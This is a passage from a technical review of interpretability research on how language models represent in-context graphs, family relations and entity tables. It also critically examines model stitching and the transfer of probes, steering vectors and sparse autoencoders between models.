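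Ransome concludes that the previous-token heads help partly through the grid, but the drop from 0.90 to 0.70 has another possible explanation. Ransome removed the directions along which the words' average vectors differ most. This makes it harder to tell which word the walk has reached, and an induction circuit also depends on that information. Three random directions out of 4,096 carry almost none of it, so removing them is a weak control. The same ambiguity affects a test by Park and colleagues, who moved the last word's vector to another word's place in the plot. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new place 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the move. The model may have used the new position on the grid, or it may have looked up what had followed the other word.

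Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks from a grid and a ring in one prompt. When the amounts were equal, the two graphs appeared in separate principal components. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend, and emphasise that the two patterns are at right angles. Principal components are always at right angles, so the right angles aren't evidence. Their steering experiment is more convincing. They took the average difference between the model's activations on grid prompts and on ring prompts, and added it to the last word's vector in new ring prompts. This moved the predictions 45% of the way towards those for the grid, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Steering worked much less well for individual links they had held out, and they conclude that copying and a representation of the graph probably work side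 by side.

Lepori and colleagues asked whether models can use the grid for anything besides continuing the walk. When the models had to continue the walk immediately, they reliably chose a valid word. When the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer, all four models struggled, although the geometry of their representations was just as good. Another task followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two rows below it. The models scored only about 40% on the four-by-four grid. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models scored above 75%, so the rule wasn't too hard for them.

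Lepori and colleagues call the learned representations largely "inert". *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) argues that worked examples can get models to use them. It also cautions that a single probe may miss some of the linearly readable information about which words are neighbours. Ransome removed one subspace, and so could have underestimated what the graph contributes.

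Copying seems to account for most of the models' performance on the basic task, and how much the grid contributes is still uncertain. If the grid is mainly a by-product, the nine models agree because they all have heads that copy from the previous token, which is a much weaker universality than a shared way of representing graphs. The experiments by Arditi, Ransome, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues all used Llama-3.1-8B, so nobody has shown that the balance between copying and geometry is the same in the other models.

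### A cone for invented families

The relation "ancestor of" holds in only one direction, unlike adjacency on a grid. Baek and colleagues test this relation in the revised version of *Investigating Representation Universality*, on the NeurIPS website, using questions about a family tree given in the prompt. They trained a cone probe to isolate a "tree-like" subspace of the residual stream. They then used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activations during a run, to verify that this subspace affects the model's answers. They report that the findings held across five models.

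In its simplest form, a cone probe learns two directions, $\mathbf{w}_0$ and $\mathbf{w}_1$, and classifies person $j$ as a descendant of person $i$ if $j$ is ahead on both:

$$\mathbf{w}_0\cdot(\mathbf{h}_j-\mathbf{h}_i)>0\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbf{w}_1\cdot(\mathbf{h}_j-\mathbf{h}_i)>0$$

This is the cone rule that many of the small family-tree networks learned. When vectors with thousands of dimensions represent only a few dozen people, two such directions almost always exist, even if the vectors are random. A successful probe is therefore informative only if it also works on families it wasn't trained on.

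Patching tests whether the model uses what the probe finds. Suppose we replace Eric's component in the subspace with Nicholas's and leave the rest of Eric's vector unchanged. If the model relies on the subspace to place people in the tree, it should now answer questions about Eric as if he had Nicholas's ancestors. Otherwise, its answers should stay the same.

This is better evidence about large models than the earlier experiments on the Kennedys, which didn't test whether Llama itself uses the structure.

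Nevertheless, the revised abstract makes more cautious claims. It drops the starvation hypothesis and concludes that the lack of ground-truth representations makes it hard to study how models represent graphs.

The researchers wrote the family tree, so they know who descends from whom, but they don't know which vectors a model should give these people. A model could answer correctly by arranging the vectors in cones, or by storing only the parent-child links and following them one at a time. A cone probe can only find cones, so even if it finds a usable tree-like subspace in five models, those models might still rely heavily on following links. Finding cones in all five also wouldn't show that an affine map would turn one model's cone into another's.

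### Names, roles and links

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) examine, among other questions, whether models use links or coordinates. Their prompts state two relations among three entities, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol." The 14 settings covered family trees, orderings such as age, positive or negative interactions, and equivalence relations. They tested 11 transformers from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, with about 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Models above roughly ten billion parameters could infer unstated relations, such as that Carol is Alice's granddaughter, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

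To find out how the models did this, Qin and colleagues ran a model on two prompts, combined activations from both runs, and had the model answer questions using the result. In one experiment, the second prompt was about Daisy, her daughter Eve and Eve's daughter Fiona. The researchers replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve". If the model had attached the fact "has mother Daisy" to Eve, it should have named Daisy as her mother. Instead, it put Eve in Beth's place in the family, treating Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter.

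This differs from facts learned in training, where a model adds what it knows about France to the vector at "France" and a linear relational embedding can often read out the capital. In these prompts, the vector at a name seems to contain the name and a role in the structure, but no list of relatives. Qin and colleagues propose that the two parts simply add up. For name $n$ in role $s$, the activation is

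$$\mathbf{a}(n,s)\approx\boldsymbol{\phi}_{\text{name}}(n)+\boldsymbol{\phi}_{\text{role}}(s)$$

If we record the same name in two roles and subtract, the name cancels out:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}=\mathbf{a}(n,s_2)-\mathbf{a}(n,s_1)\approx\boldsymbol{\phi}_{\text{role}}(s_2)-\boldsymbol{\phi}_{\text{role}}(s_1)$$

The vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ should then work for any name. Qin and colleagues estimated it from one set of names and tested it on prompts with different names. They added it to the representation of the person in the first role and subtracted it from that of the person in the second. In most settings and models, the model answered as if the two people had swapped roles.

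A third experiment tested whether models store links between people or coordinates for each person. If a model assigns coordinates as it reads, Carol's activations should reflect everything that came before her in the prompt. The researchers took the activations for "has daughter Carol" from the prompt "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", in which Carol is Alice's sister. They put these into the original prompt, in which Alice has daughter Beth and Carol is Alice's granddaughter. A model that relied on coordinates would answer "sister". A model that stored links would combine "Alice has daughter Beth" with "Beth has daughter Carol" and answer "granddaughter". The models generally answered "granddaughter".

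This counts against the idea that large models place an invented family in a cone, since a cone is a set of coordinates. But in some conditions the answers shifted towards what coordinates would predict, and a few came close to matching it. These exceptions were most noticeable for family trees, which small networks do learn as a cone. Coordinates also have little advantage over following links when a chain has only two links, but following links takes more steps in a large family. Repeating the experiment with chains of five or six people would test the cone more fairly.

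The models also shared a way of looking up answers. In a transformer, each position has keys, which determine when the model retrieves something from it, and values, which are what the model retrieves. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", the models first used Beth's name to find her role, then used the mother's role to find the name "Alice". When Qin and colleagues edited only the second step, the models still named Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother, so their answers were inconsistent.

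The agreement across models is impressive, but it has limits. Replacing Beth with Eve worked as predicted in every model and setting, provided that the model could do the task. Small models that couldn't do it are therefore not evidence either way, although we would most expect a different mechanism in them. All 11 models are transformers, and Mamba has no keys and values of this kind. Finally, models can share an organisation without sharing coordinates. If an affine map with matrix $P$ connects two models' activations, its offset cancels in the subtraction, and the second model's role-swap vector should be $P\boldsymbol{\delta}$. If $P\boldsymbol{\delta}$ failed to swap roles in the second model, the two models would share the additive scheme but not, under that map, the same encoding of roles.

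### A table of entities and relations

A longer text may give several facts about each person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts in which, for example, Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Such a text fills a table:

| | Relation 1: born in | Relation 2: lives in |
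|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

Dai and colleagues found that the vector at "Berlin" contains the word's place in this table (entity 2, relation 2). The numbers follow the order in which the text introduces people and relations. Two to five directions in the middle layers were enough to predict both numbers almost perfectly, and the cells formed a rough grid when plotted along the first two directions.

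To test whether models use these positions, the researchers moved the vectors for answers such as "Berlin" across the plane towards 10,000 sampled points. They then asked a question that gave only an example of the relation ("given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?"). "Berlin" scored highest while its vector was in the cell for entity 2 and relation 2, and its score fell smoothly as the vector moved away. Disturbing the vectors within this subspace sharply reduced accuracy, whereas equally strong disturbances in a random subspace had little or no effect. When the researchers moved the example answer to the next relation, the model shifted towards the answer for that relation.

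A projection fitted on texts about one domain, such as countries, often predicted table positions poorly in another. Dai and colleagues improved the fit by shifting the vectors, and they conclude that the domains share a consistent structure. This evidence is weak, because they calculated a separate shift for each cell. That moves every cell's average to the right place whether or not the domains share a structure, so the fit was almost certain to improve. A single shift for the whole table would be a better test.

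The table positions resemble the roles Qin and colleagues found, and may partly be the same thing. In "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", Beth is both the middle generation and the second person introduced. Qin and colleagues showed that a word's position in the text doesn't explain their results, but order of introduction is a different property. If the prompt instead reads "Beth has daughter Carol; Alice has daughter Beth", Beth is introduced first but is still the middle generation. Testing a role vector from the original prompt on this one would show whether the vector encodes her generation or the order in which she was introduced. Order can't be the whole explanation for the table, because relations with similar meanings had similar positions in it.

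Dai and colleagues found the table in both models they tested, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and across five domains. The two models come from different developers, but both are transformers with about eight billion parameters, so the study can't show whether a much smaller or larger model has the same kind of table.

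## Joining the layers of two models

Even if Llama and Qwen both place people and relations in a table, Llama's later layers might not be able to use Qwen's vectors. Model stitching tests directly whether they can. Researchers join the early layers of one model to the late layers of another through a small trained map, then measure how well the joined model predicts text.

### The procedure

Let A be the model that supplies the early layers and B the one that supplies the late layers.

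1. Choose where to cut each model. Keep A's first $k$ layers and everything in B after layer $l$.
2. Freeze both models, so that training can't change their weights.
3. Put one affine map, $T(\mathbf{h})=\mathbf{h}P+\mathbf{b}$, between the two parts.
4. Run text through A's layers, apply the map to the vector at every token position, and run B's remaining layers on the results.
5. Train $P$ and $\mathbf{b}$, and nothing else.
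6. Measure the joined model's loss on new text and compare it with the losses of A and B alone.

The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, so lower is better. A loss of 2.36 corresponds to a typical probability (geometric mean) of 9.4%, and a loss of 3.28 corresponds to 3.8%. Spreading the probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8.

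If the two models have different tokenizers, A's positions don't line up with B's tokens. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by joining only models from the same family. Baek and colleagues keep A's positions and treat the first token that B's tokenizer finds in the remaining text as the correct one. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, pair tokens by where they end. Suppose B splits "Jacqueline" into "Jacqu" and "eline", while A splits it into "Jac", "quel" and "ine". "Jacqu" ends at the fifth letter, so it is paired with "quel", the first of A's tokens to end there or later. By that point A has processed two more letters than B, so the paired vectors don't represent quite the same text.

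### Two training targets

Baek and colleagues train the map to make the joined model predict the next token $v_{t+1}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}=-\frac1N\sum_t \log p_{\text{joined}}(v_{t+1}\mid v_1,\dots,v_t)$$

Chen and colleagues train it to reproduce B's own vector at the same point in the same text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}=\frac1N\sum_t \lVert T(\mathbf{h}^A_t)-\mathbf{h}^B_t\rVert^2$$

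They also train a second map from B back to A, with a penalty that pushes the two maps to undo each other. They chose this target mainly to save computation, because the first target requires passing gradients back through all of B's remaining layers, but it is also a stricter test.

For example, suppose A's vector at the end of "The capital of France is" already determines the answer "Paris", but in a form unlike anything in B. Training on the next token can still succeed, because the map only has to send this vector to some point from which B's layers produce "Paris". The map then creates a correspondence that the models' own representations lack. With the second target, the map is scored on how closely its output matches the vector B computes from the same words, not on whether B's layers then produce "Paris".

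The second target has the opposite weakness. Squared error gives most weight to the directions along which B's vectors vary most. If a person's generation accounts for a thousandth of the variance, the map can lose it entirely and still fit well, and B will then confuse parents with children. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) describes the same trade-off in image classifiers, where training on the task can be too lenient and matching the vectors too strict. It also uses targets in between, such as matching B's full output probabilities or its activations in each of the later layers.

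A good join is stronger evidence that two models share representations if the map between them was trained only to match model B's vectors. Training the map to lower the prediction loss in any way instead makes a failed join stronger evidence that the models differ.

### How much the map can do

Pythia-410M's residual stream has 1,024 dimensions and Pythia-1.4B's has 2,048, so an affine map from the first to the second has 1,024 × 2,048 + 2,048 parameters, or about 2.1 million. That is about 4% of the roughly 50 million parameters in a single layer of Pythia-1.4B. The map treats each position separately, so it can't move information from "France" to the end of the sentence. Either A has already done this or B still has to.

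The map's 2.1 million parameters are few for predicting web text but many for describing the Kennedy family tree. Eighteen yes-or-no questions about every ordered pair among 30 people have only 15,660 answers in total.

A rotation is much more restricted, since it can't stretch or drop anything. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) used one to connect the word embeddings of a small model trained only on French with those of GPT-2. The rotation was fitted on 194 pairs of translated words. In 48 held-out pairs, the nearest English word was the right translation 69% of the time. The figure was only 25% for an English model that had trained on more text than GPT-2 but had failed to learn grammar. The test was small and covered only single words, but the rotation can't have created the match.

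### Joins in the middle layers

Baek and colleagues joined models from the OPT family (1.3, 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters) and the Pythia family (410 million, 1.4 and 2.8 billion), and joined Mistral-7B to Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each map on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and measured the loss on 2,000 other samples. When they cut both models at the same relative depth, the joined models worked over a range of depths, with losses somewhat above the average of the two original models. The joined models wrote fluent text that was not always correct. For example, Pythia-410M joined to Pythia-1.4B a fifth of the way through their layers wrote that functional MRI produces "images of the heart".

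They then held the cut in one model fixed and varied the other:

- Joins from the embedding layer, which holds the token vectors before any processing, failed almost everywhere.
- Vectors from the middle layers could enter the other model at many depths, including very early ones. The first 16 layers of Pythia-410M could feed layer 2 of Pythia-1.4B.
- The later the vectors entered the second model, the worse the result.

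Baek and colleagues conclude that models of different sizes may go through the same two stages that their CKA scores had suggested, first forming concepts and then predicting the next token. The pattern fits that account, but most of it would also appear if the joined model had too few layers. Half of Pythia-410M followed by the last three layers of Pythia-1.4B has 15 layers, while each original has 24. Joining the embedding layer to the middle of another model skips all the layers that would have combined the words, and the map between the two models can't replace those layers because it works on one position at a time.

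The successful join into layer 2 is also less impressive than it looks, because the 22 layers of Pythia-1.4B that remain after the join are nearly a whole language model and may need little more than the identity of each token. Baek and colleagues themselves interpret the result as a sign that middle-layer vectors still contain token-level information. *Model Stitching*, a 2022 workshop paper, had already reported the unexpected result that joins from late layers into much earlier ones could reach high accuracy in small image classifiers.

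Chen and colleagues joined a small model and a large model in each of three families. They fixed a layer in the small model and chose the layer in the large model whose activations correlated best with that layer's. The Pythia and GPT-2 joins are near the middle of the network, and the Gemma join is about three quarters of the way up. They trained on 180,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public collection, and measured the losses on 1,000 other documents.

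| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small first, then large | Large first, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

All six joined models are worse than the small model on its own. Chen and colleagues describe the small model as the bottleneck, which fits GPT-2 small followed by GPT-2 medium, where the loss is only 0.01 above the small model's. The other five have losses well above the small model's, which a bottleneck wouldn't explain. For example, Gemma-2 2B typically gives the right token a probability of 8.0% and Gemma-2 9B gives it 9.4%, but the two joined in that order give it 3.8%.

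Still, these losses are far below what mismatched vectors would produce, and the map was not tuned to the prediction task. This is good evidence, particularly for GPT-2, that two sizes of one model share much of what they represent halfway through. "Highly similar" seems too strong for the Gemma pair, though Chen and colleagues use the phrase for small and large models in the abstract of the final NeurIPS version, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025).

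Chen and colleagues also mapped vectors from one model to the other and back, then continued running the original model. This raised the loss by less than 1% when the vectors came from the small model and by 1.4% to 13% when they came from the large one. These results are less informative because no layer of the other model runs in between. They mainly measure how well the two maps undo each other, which the penalty trained them to do, and how much of the large model's activity fits into fewer dimensions.

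### Borrowing another model's output head

Gorbett and Jana ran all of model A, mapped its final vector into model B's space, and used only B's output head, the matrix that turns a final vector into scores for the next token. They fitted the map by regression on 4,000 examples and tried 34 pairs of models, many from different developers, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

The first test was 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam on which guessing gives 25%.

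| Model 1 (% correct alone) | Model 2 (% correct alone) | 1's layers, 2's head | 2's layers, 1's head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (58) | Qwen2.5-7B (70) | 48 | 68 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (42) | Llama-3-8B (58) | 36 | 58 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (42) | Qwen2.5-7B (70) | 28 | 69 |
| Gemma-3-270M (22) | Llama-3-8B (58) | 20 | 49 |
| Gemma-3-270M (22) | Qwen2.5-7B (70) | 21 | 68 |

The score depends mostly on which model's layers process the question. Qwen's layers score 68% when joined to the head of a tiny Gemma model that on its own scores no better than chance. The head contributes little here except a direction for each of the letters A to D.

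Writing whole answers was harder for the joined models. Two language models graded the answers out of 10, and the working pairs scored between 3.9 and 4.7, compared with 6.5 to 7.1 for large models alone. Qwen2.5-7B with Llama's head scored 4.47, not much above the 4.00 that the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored alone. Among 23 pairs of larger models, quality correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenizers split text identically. Every pair that joined Gemma to a model from another family failed, and in those pairs the tokenizers matched less than a quarter of the time. A shared tokenizer wasn't enough for small models, since Llama-3.2-1B scored only 1.83 with the head of Llama-3-8B. Quality also depended on which model supplied the head. Mistral-Nemo scored 4.13 with Qwen2.5-14B's head, while Qwen2.5-14B scored 1.86 with Mistral-Nemo's, even though the tokenizer overlap was the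 same.

Gorbett and Jana also tried joining Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B at earlier layers. At a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth, the joined models got 0% on MMLU in both directions, and accuracy appeared only in the last one or two layers. They conclude that the models share the geometry of their outputs but not deeper computation.

This seems to contradict the joins in the middle layers, but the experiments may not be comparable. Gorbett and Jana describe decoding the mapped vectors through B's output head and don't mention running B's remaining layers first. If those layers didn't run, even a perfect map would score 0%, because B's head can't normally decode B's own middle-layer vectors into sensible text. They also report that the maps at every depth fit to machine precision, but the mapped vectors can't have equalled B's. With 1.55 million token pairs and about 4,000 parameters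 per output dimension, an exact fit would require an exactly linear relationship. An exact fit would also have made B behave normally if its remaining layers had run. The depth result is therefore weak evidence that middle layers can't align, and Chen and colleagues got working joins there with the same kind of regression, though only within model families.

### Why the last layer should align

Theory gives a reason to expect an affine map to work at the last layer. Gorbett and Jana cite Roeder and colleagues (2020), who showed that for a broad class of models, two models trained on the same data with the same architecture have final representations that differ only by an invertible linear map. Results like this, called identifiability theorems, establish how far a model's behaviour determines its representations.

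The core of the argument is short. To predict the next token after a text $x$, model A takes the inner product of its final vector $\mathbf{f}(x)$ with an output vector $\mathbf{u}_y$ for each token $y$, then converts these scores into probabilities. Comparing each token with a fixed reference token $y_0$ gives

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=\mathbf{f}(x)\cdot(\mathbf{u}_y-\mathbf{u}_{y_0})$$

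Model B has its own final vector $\mathbf{g}(x)$ and output vectors $\mathbf{w}_y$. If both models give exactly the same probabilities, then for every text and token

$$\mathbf{f}(x)\cdot(\mathbf{u}_y-\mathbf{u}_{y_0})=\mathbf{g}(x)\cdot(\mathbf{w}_y-\mathbf{w}_{y_0})$$

Now pick as many tokens as $\mathbf{g}$ has dimensions, chosen so that B's difference vectors are linearly independent. Put A's differences into the columns of a matrix $U$ and B's into the columns of $W$. Then $U^\top\mathbf{f}(x)=W^\top\mathbf{g}(x)$, and since $W$ is invertible,

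$$\mathbf{g}(x)=(W^\top)^{-1}U^\top\,\mathbf{f}(x)$$

A single matrix converts A's final vector into B's for every possible text.

The equations compare the same token in both models, which may be why tokenizer overlap matters so much to Gorbett and Jana's results. They also involve only the final vector, and two networks can compute the same function in completely different ways, so the theorem doesn't constrain the middle layers. An affine match at the last layer is roughly what we should expect from any two models that predict text well, so it is little evidence that they encode "parent of" alike. A match in the middle layers is more informative because the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

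Even at the last layer, the argument works only if the two models' probabilities are exactly equal. Suppose one coordinate of the final vector affects only two very rare tokens, raising the score of one and lowering that of the other. If both tokens always have a probability below one in a million, two models can have completely unrelated values in this coordinate and still agree on every probability to within a few parts in a million. No linear map could then recover one model's coordinate from the other's. The theorem excludes this case because it requires the ratio between the two rare tokens' probabilities to match as well, but a mismatch in that ratio barely changes a loss averaged over ordinary text. The theorem by Marconato and colleagues on which relations are linear also assumes exactly equal probabilities.

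### Unlike networks that join well

The most serious objection to stitching comes from research on image classifiers. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) showed that networks can be stitched together successfully even when they represent very different information.

Smith and colleagues started with pictures of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where every 0 was on red, every 1 on green, and so on. One network had learned to use only the shape of the digit, and another only the colour. When they fed the output of the colour network's early layers into the shape network's late layers, the joined network was more accurate than the shape network alone, regardless of the layer at which they joined them.

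Some information about shape might have leaked through the colour network, so they removed the digits altogether. They trained and tested the map on plain patches of colour, and fed the result into a network trained on grey digits. The joined network got 100% right, compared with 99% for the grey-digit network on its own task. Finally, they replaced the early layers with random noise, made by scattering points around ten random vectors, one per class, and this joined just as well.

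This is because the map only needs to send ten clusters to ten places. For example, it can send red to a place where the later layers output "0" and green to one where they output "1". A linear map with enough input dimensions can do this for almost any ten clusters.

Smith and colleagues reject the argument, made by some earlier researchers, that two representations serving the same purpose must in some sense encode similar information. Their reason is that a network that has learned a shortcut, such as the background colour, can fail as soon as the shortcut stops working. Their definition seems more useful for interpretability, since researchers want to know what a model relies on.

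The objection applies to some language tasks more than others. Predicting web text involves tens of thousands of possible tokens and widely varying contexts, so a small map can't succeed by sending a few clusters to the right places. But a late layer of A may already contain A's prediction. The map could then translate it into B's code for the same token, and B's remaining layers would only have to preserve it, which is easy in a residual stream because each layer adds to what is there. A yes-or-no question about a family is even closer to the coloured digits. If A's vector separates "yes" from "no" linearly, a map trained on the answers can send each to the matching side in B, whether A computed the answer from generations, a list of links or memory.

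Matching B's vectors removes part of the problem. Training on grey digits doesn't teach a network to respond to a patch of red as it does to a 0, so copying its response to red doesn't help the map produce the answer "0". But if the map is trained on the original pictures, where colour and digit always go together, it could still learn to translate red into the average vector for 0.

Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a more direct remedy. They start from random noise and adjust it until A represents it almost exactly as it represents a real picture. They then train the map on these artificial inputs, using B's responses to them as the target, and test it on real pictures. If A represents only colour, the artificial version of a red 0 may contain no digit. B, which uses shape, will respond to it differently from the real picture, so the map will learn the wrong response for that picture.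 They report that this version of the test corrects the failures found by Smith and colleagues, and that image classifiers hardened against deliberate tampering are less similar to ordinary ones than earlier joins had suggested. They tested only image classifiers. The method would be harder to apply to text, because tokens can't be changed gradually as pixels can.

### Controls for a test of relations

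The simplest control is to repeat the join with an untrained copy of A. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests using a randomly initialised network to measure how much of the joined model's performance comes from learning in the map. An untrained transformer's outputs still contain information about which tokens it received, so B might do quite well with one if the join is early. Suppose B alone has a loss of 2.8 and the joined model has 3.1. A loss of 7.0 with the untrained copy would show that A's training matters a great deal, while a loss of 3.3 would show that the joined model's performance comes almost entirely from B.

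The test text should also be of a different kind from the text used to fit the map. Gorbett and Jana did this with embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They fitted maps on Wikipedia articles and film reviews, then used them to classify other texts. On one set of news articles, accuracy was 71 to 86%, compared with 92 to 93% for a classifier using the target model's own vectors. On DBpedia, a collection of short encyclopedia entries, it was 54 to 80%, compared with 99%.

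Agreement between models on ordinary text may have little to do with meaning. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared language models on several kinds of text, with 750 items of each. Alignment was highest for natural sentences, but still 0.38 for shuffled lists of real words and 0.31 for lists of made-up words, which express no relations.

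A joined model can also fail on relations with little effect on its average loss. If one token in a thousand depends on knowing who is whose parent, and the join raises the loss on those tokens by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.005. That would be half the gap in loss that Chen and colleagues found between GPT-2 small and its join with GPT-2 medium.

To test relations specifically, a researcher could fit the map by regression on general text that contains no family trees. A would then read a prompt about an invented family, and B's later layers would have to answer questions about it. Before the join, the researcher could replace Eric's vector in A with Nicholas's. If B's answers changed to fit Nicholas's place in the family, B would be using A's encoding of the relation. The map is unlikely to have supplied that encoding, because it was never trained on families.

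The same test would be especially informative between a transformer and Mamba. The language models that Baek, Chen, Gorbett and their colleagues joined were all transformers. Mamba also has a residual stream, so an affine map could connect the two in principle. However, a map that works on each position separately couldn't correct for the one-position delay that Wang and colleagues found in Mamba's induction circuit. If a join failed for that reason, the models might still represent the relation in the same way but at different positions. The researcher would therefore also have to try a map that takes its input from the neighbouring position.

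## Carrying probes, steering vectors and dictionaries from one model to another

Model stitching feeds all of one model's activations into another model's layers. Researchers may instead want to move only one tool, such as a probe that detects false statements, a steering vector that changes a model's tone, or the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If two models share their representations up to an affine map, we can calculate what each tool should become in the second model, then test whether it works there.

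### A different rule for each tool

Suppose one affine map takes model A's vectors to model B's, and another goes back:

$$\mathbf{h}_B\approx M\mathbf{h}_A+\mathbf{b},\qquad \mathbf{h}_A\approx N\mathbf{h}_B+\mathbf{c}$$

If the models have the same width and $M$ is invertible, $N$ can be its inverse. If the widths differ, $M$ has no inverse, so researchers fit $N$ separately or train both maps together.

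A steering vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is a change to an activation. To find the matching change in B, we map the activation with and without it and subtract:

$$\big(M(\mathbf{h}_A+\boldsymbol{\delta})+\mathbf{b}\big)-\big(M\mathbf{h}_A+\mathbf{b}\big)=M\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

The offset cancels, so we only need to multiply the steering vector by $M$.

A linear probe computes a score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_A$. To use it on B, we first take B's activation back into A's space:

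$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(N\mathbf{h}_B+\mathbf{c})=(N^\top\mathbf{w})\cdot\mathbf{h}_B+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}$$

The probe's direction in B is therefore $N^\top\mathbf{w}$, which uses the transpose of the reverse map. The last term is the same for every input, so it only shifts the threshold between yes and no.

A two-dimensional example shows what happens if we mix up these rules. Model A again represents each Kennedy by generation and sex (1 for men, −1 for women). In model B, the first coordinate is the generation plus twice the sex, and the second is the sex:

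$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad N=M^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In A, the probe $\mathbf{w}=(1,0)$ reads off the generation. Transforming it by the correct rule gives $(1,-2)$, while transforming it like a steering vector leaves it at $(1,0)$.

| Person | Model A | Model B | Score with $N^\top\mathbf{w}$ | Score with $M\mathbf{w}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph | (3, 1) | (5, 1) | 3 | 5 |
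| Rose, his wife | (3, −1) | (1, −1) | 3 | 1 |
| John, their son | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| Caroline, John's daughter | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 | −1 |

The correct probe gives everyone's generation. The other one places John three generations above his mother.

Using the probe rule to carry over a steering vector also gives the wrong result. In A, adding $(1,0)$ to John's vector moves him up one generation, to the position of his father, Joseph. The steering rule gives $(1,0)$ in B as well, which moves John from (4, 1) to Joseph's position at (5, 1). The probe rule gives $(1,-2)$, which moves him to (5, −1), and in B that represents a woman of generation 7.

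The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so both rules give the same vector for a rotation. The mistake therefore matters only when the map between models also stretches or shears.

An SAE needs both rules. Its encoder is a set of probes, one for each feature, and its decoder is a set of directions that it adds up to rebuild the activation. If the encoder computes $\sigma(W_e\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_e)$, where $\sigma$ switches off most features, and the decoder computes $W_d\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$ from the resulting feature activities $\mathbf{f}$, the version for B is

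$$W_e'=W_eN,\quad \mathbf{b}_e'=W_e\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{b}_e,\quad W_d'=MW_d,\quad \mathbf{b}_d'=M\mathbf{b}_d+\mathbf{b}$$

Chen and colleagues derived these formulas by mapping B's activation into A, running the original SAE there, and mapping the result back. The three steps combine into a single SAE for B, which requires no training on B's activations.

### The same model with another seed

Transfer is easiest between two copies of one model that differ only in their random seed. *Features of SAEs are universal* compared nine such copies of Pythia-70M and found that an SAE from one copy could reconstruct another copy's activations after a single rotation. However, the post also found that in a much smaller transformer trained on strings of brackets, an SAE could reconstruct random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, so a high reconstruction score is weak evidence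 about individual features. The accompanying preprint, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), used a more informative test. It ran the same SAE on two copies' activations for the same text and correlated how strongly each feature responded.

Without the rotation, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the layer. The rotation raised it to between 0.25 and 0.44, and 15 to 51% of features then had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation clearly lines up some features. But a correlation of 0.44 corresponds to only about 19% of the variance in a feature's activity, so many features still respond to different text in the two copies. The preprint doesn't test whether a full affine map would do better.

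McCann also argues that the rotation between two copies behaves as if it were drawn uniformly at random from all possible rotations. Its distance from the identity matrix averages 31.99, close to the value of about 32 expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. Its eigenvalues also spread evenly around the unit circle, as they would for a random rotation.

Even a very orderly change of coordinates can pass both tests. If the second copy stored each of the 512 numbers one place further down the list and moved the last one to the top, the change would have a distance of exactly 32 from the identity and evenly spaced eigenvalues. The preprint rules out reorderings with a separate check, but other orderly rotations could pass all these tests.

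Another of the preprint's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. When McCann trained a separate SAE on each copy, the decoder directions matched closely without any rotation, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 at most layers. Under a random rotation, the best match for a direction among 4,096 others in 512 dimensions should have a cosine of only about $\sqrt{2\ln 4096/512}\approx0.18$. The SAEs may have started from the same random weights and kept much of them, in which case the match would come from the SAEs and not from the models. The post invites scrutiny of the claim that the rotation is random, which could start with this discrepancy.

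In the preprint, McCann built steering vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers in one copy and added them, unrotated, to the others. The vectors changed the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original copy's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure is KL divergence, which has no sign, so the result doesn't show that the vectors pushed the other copies the opposite way. The preprint doesn't show that rotating the vectors first fixes the transfer; the post lists this as a prediction.

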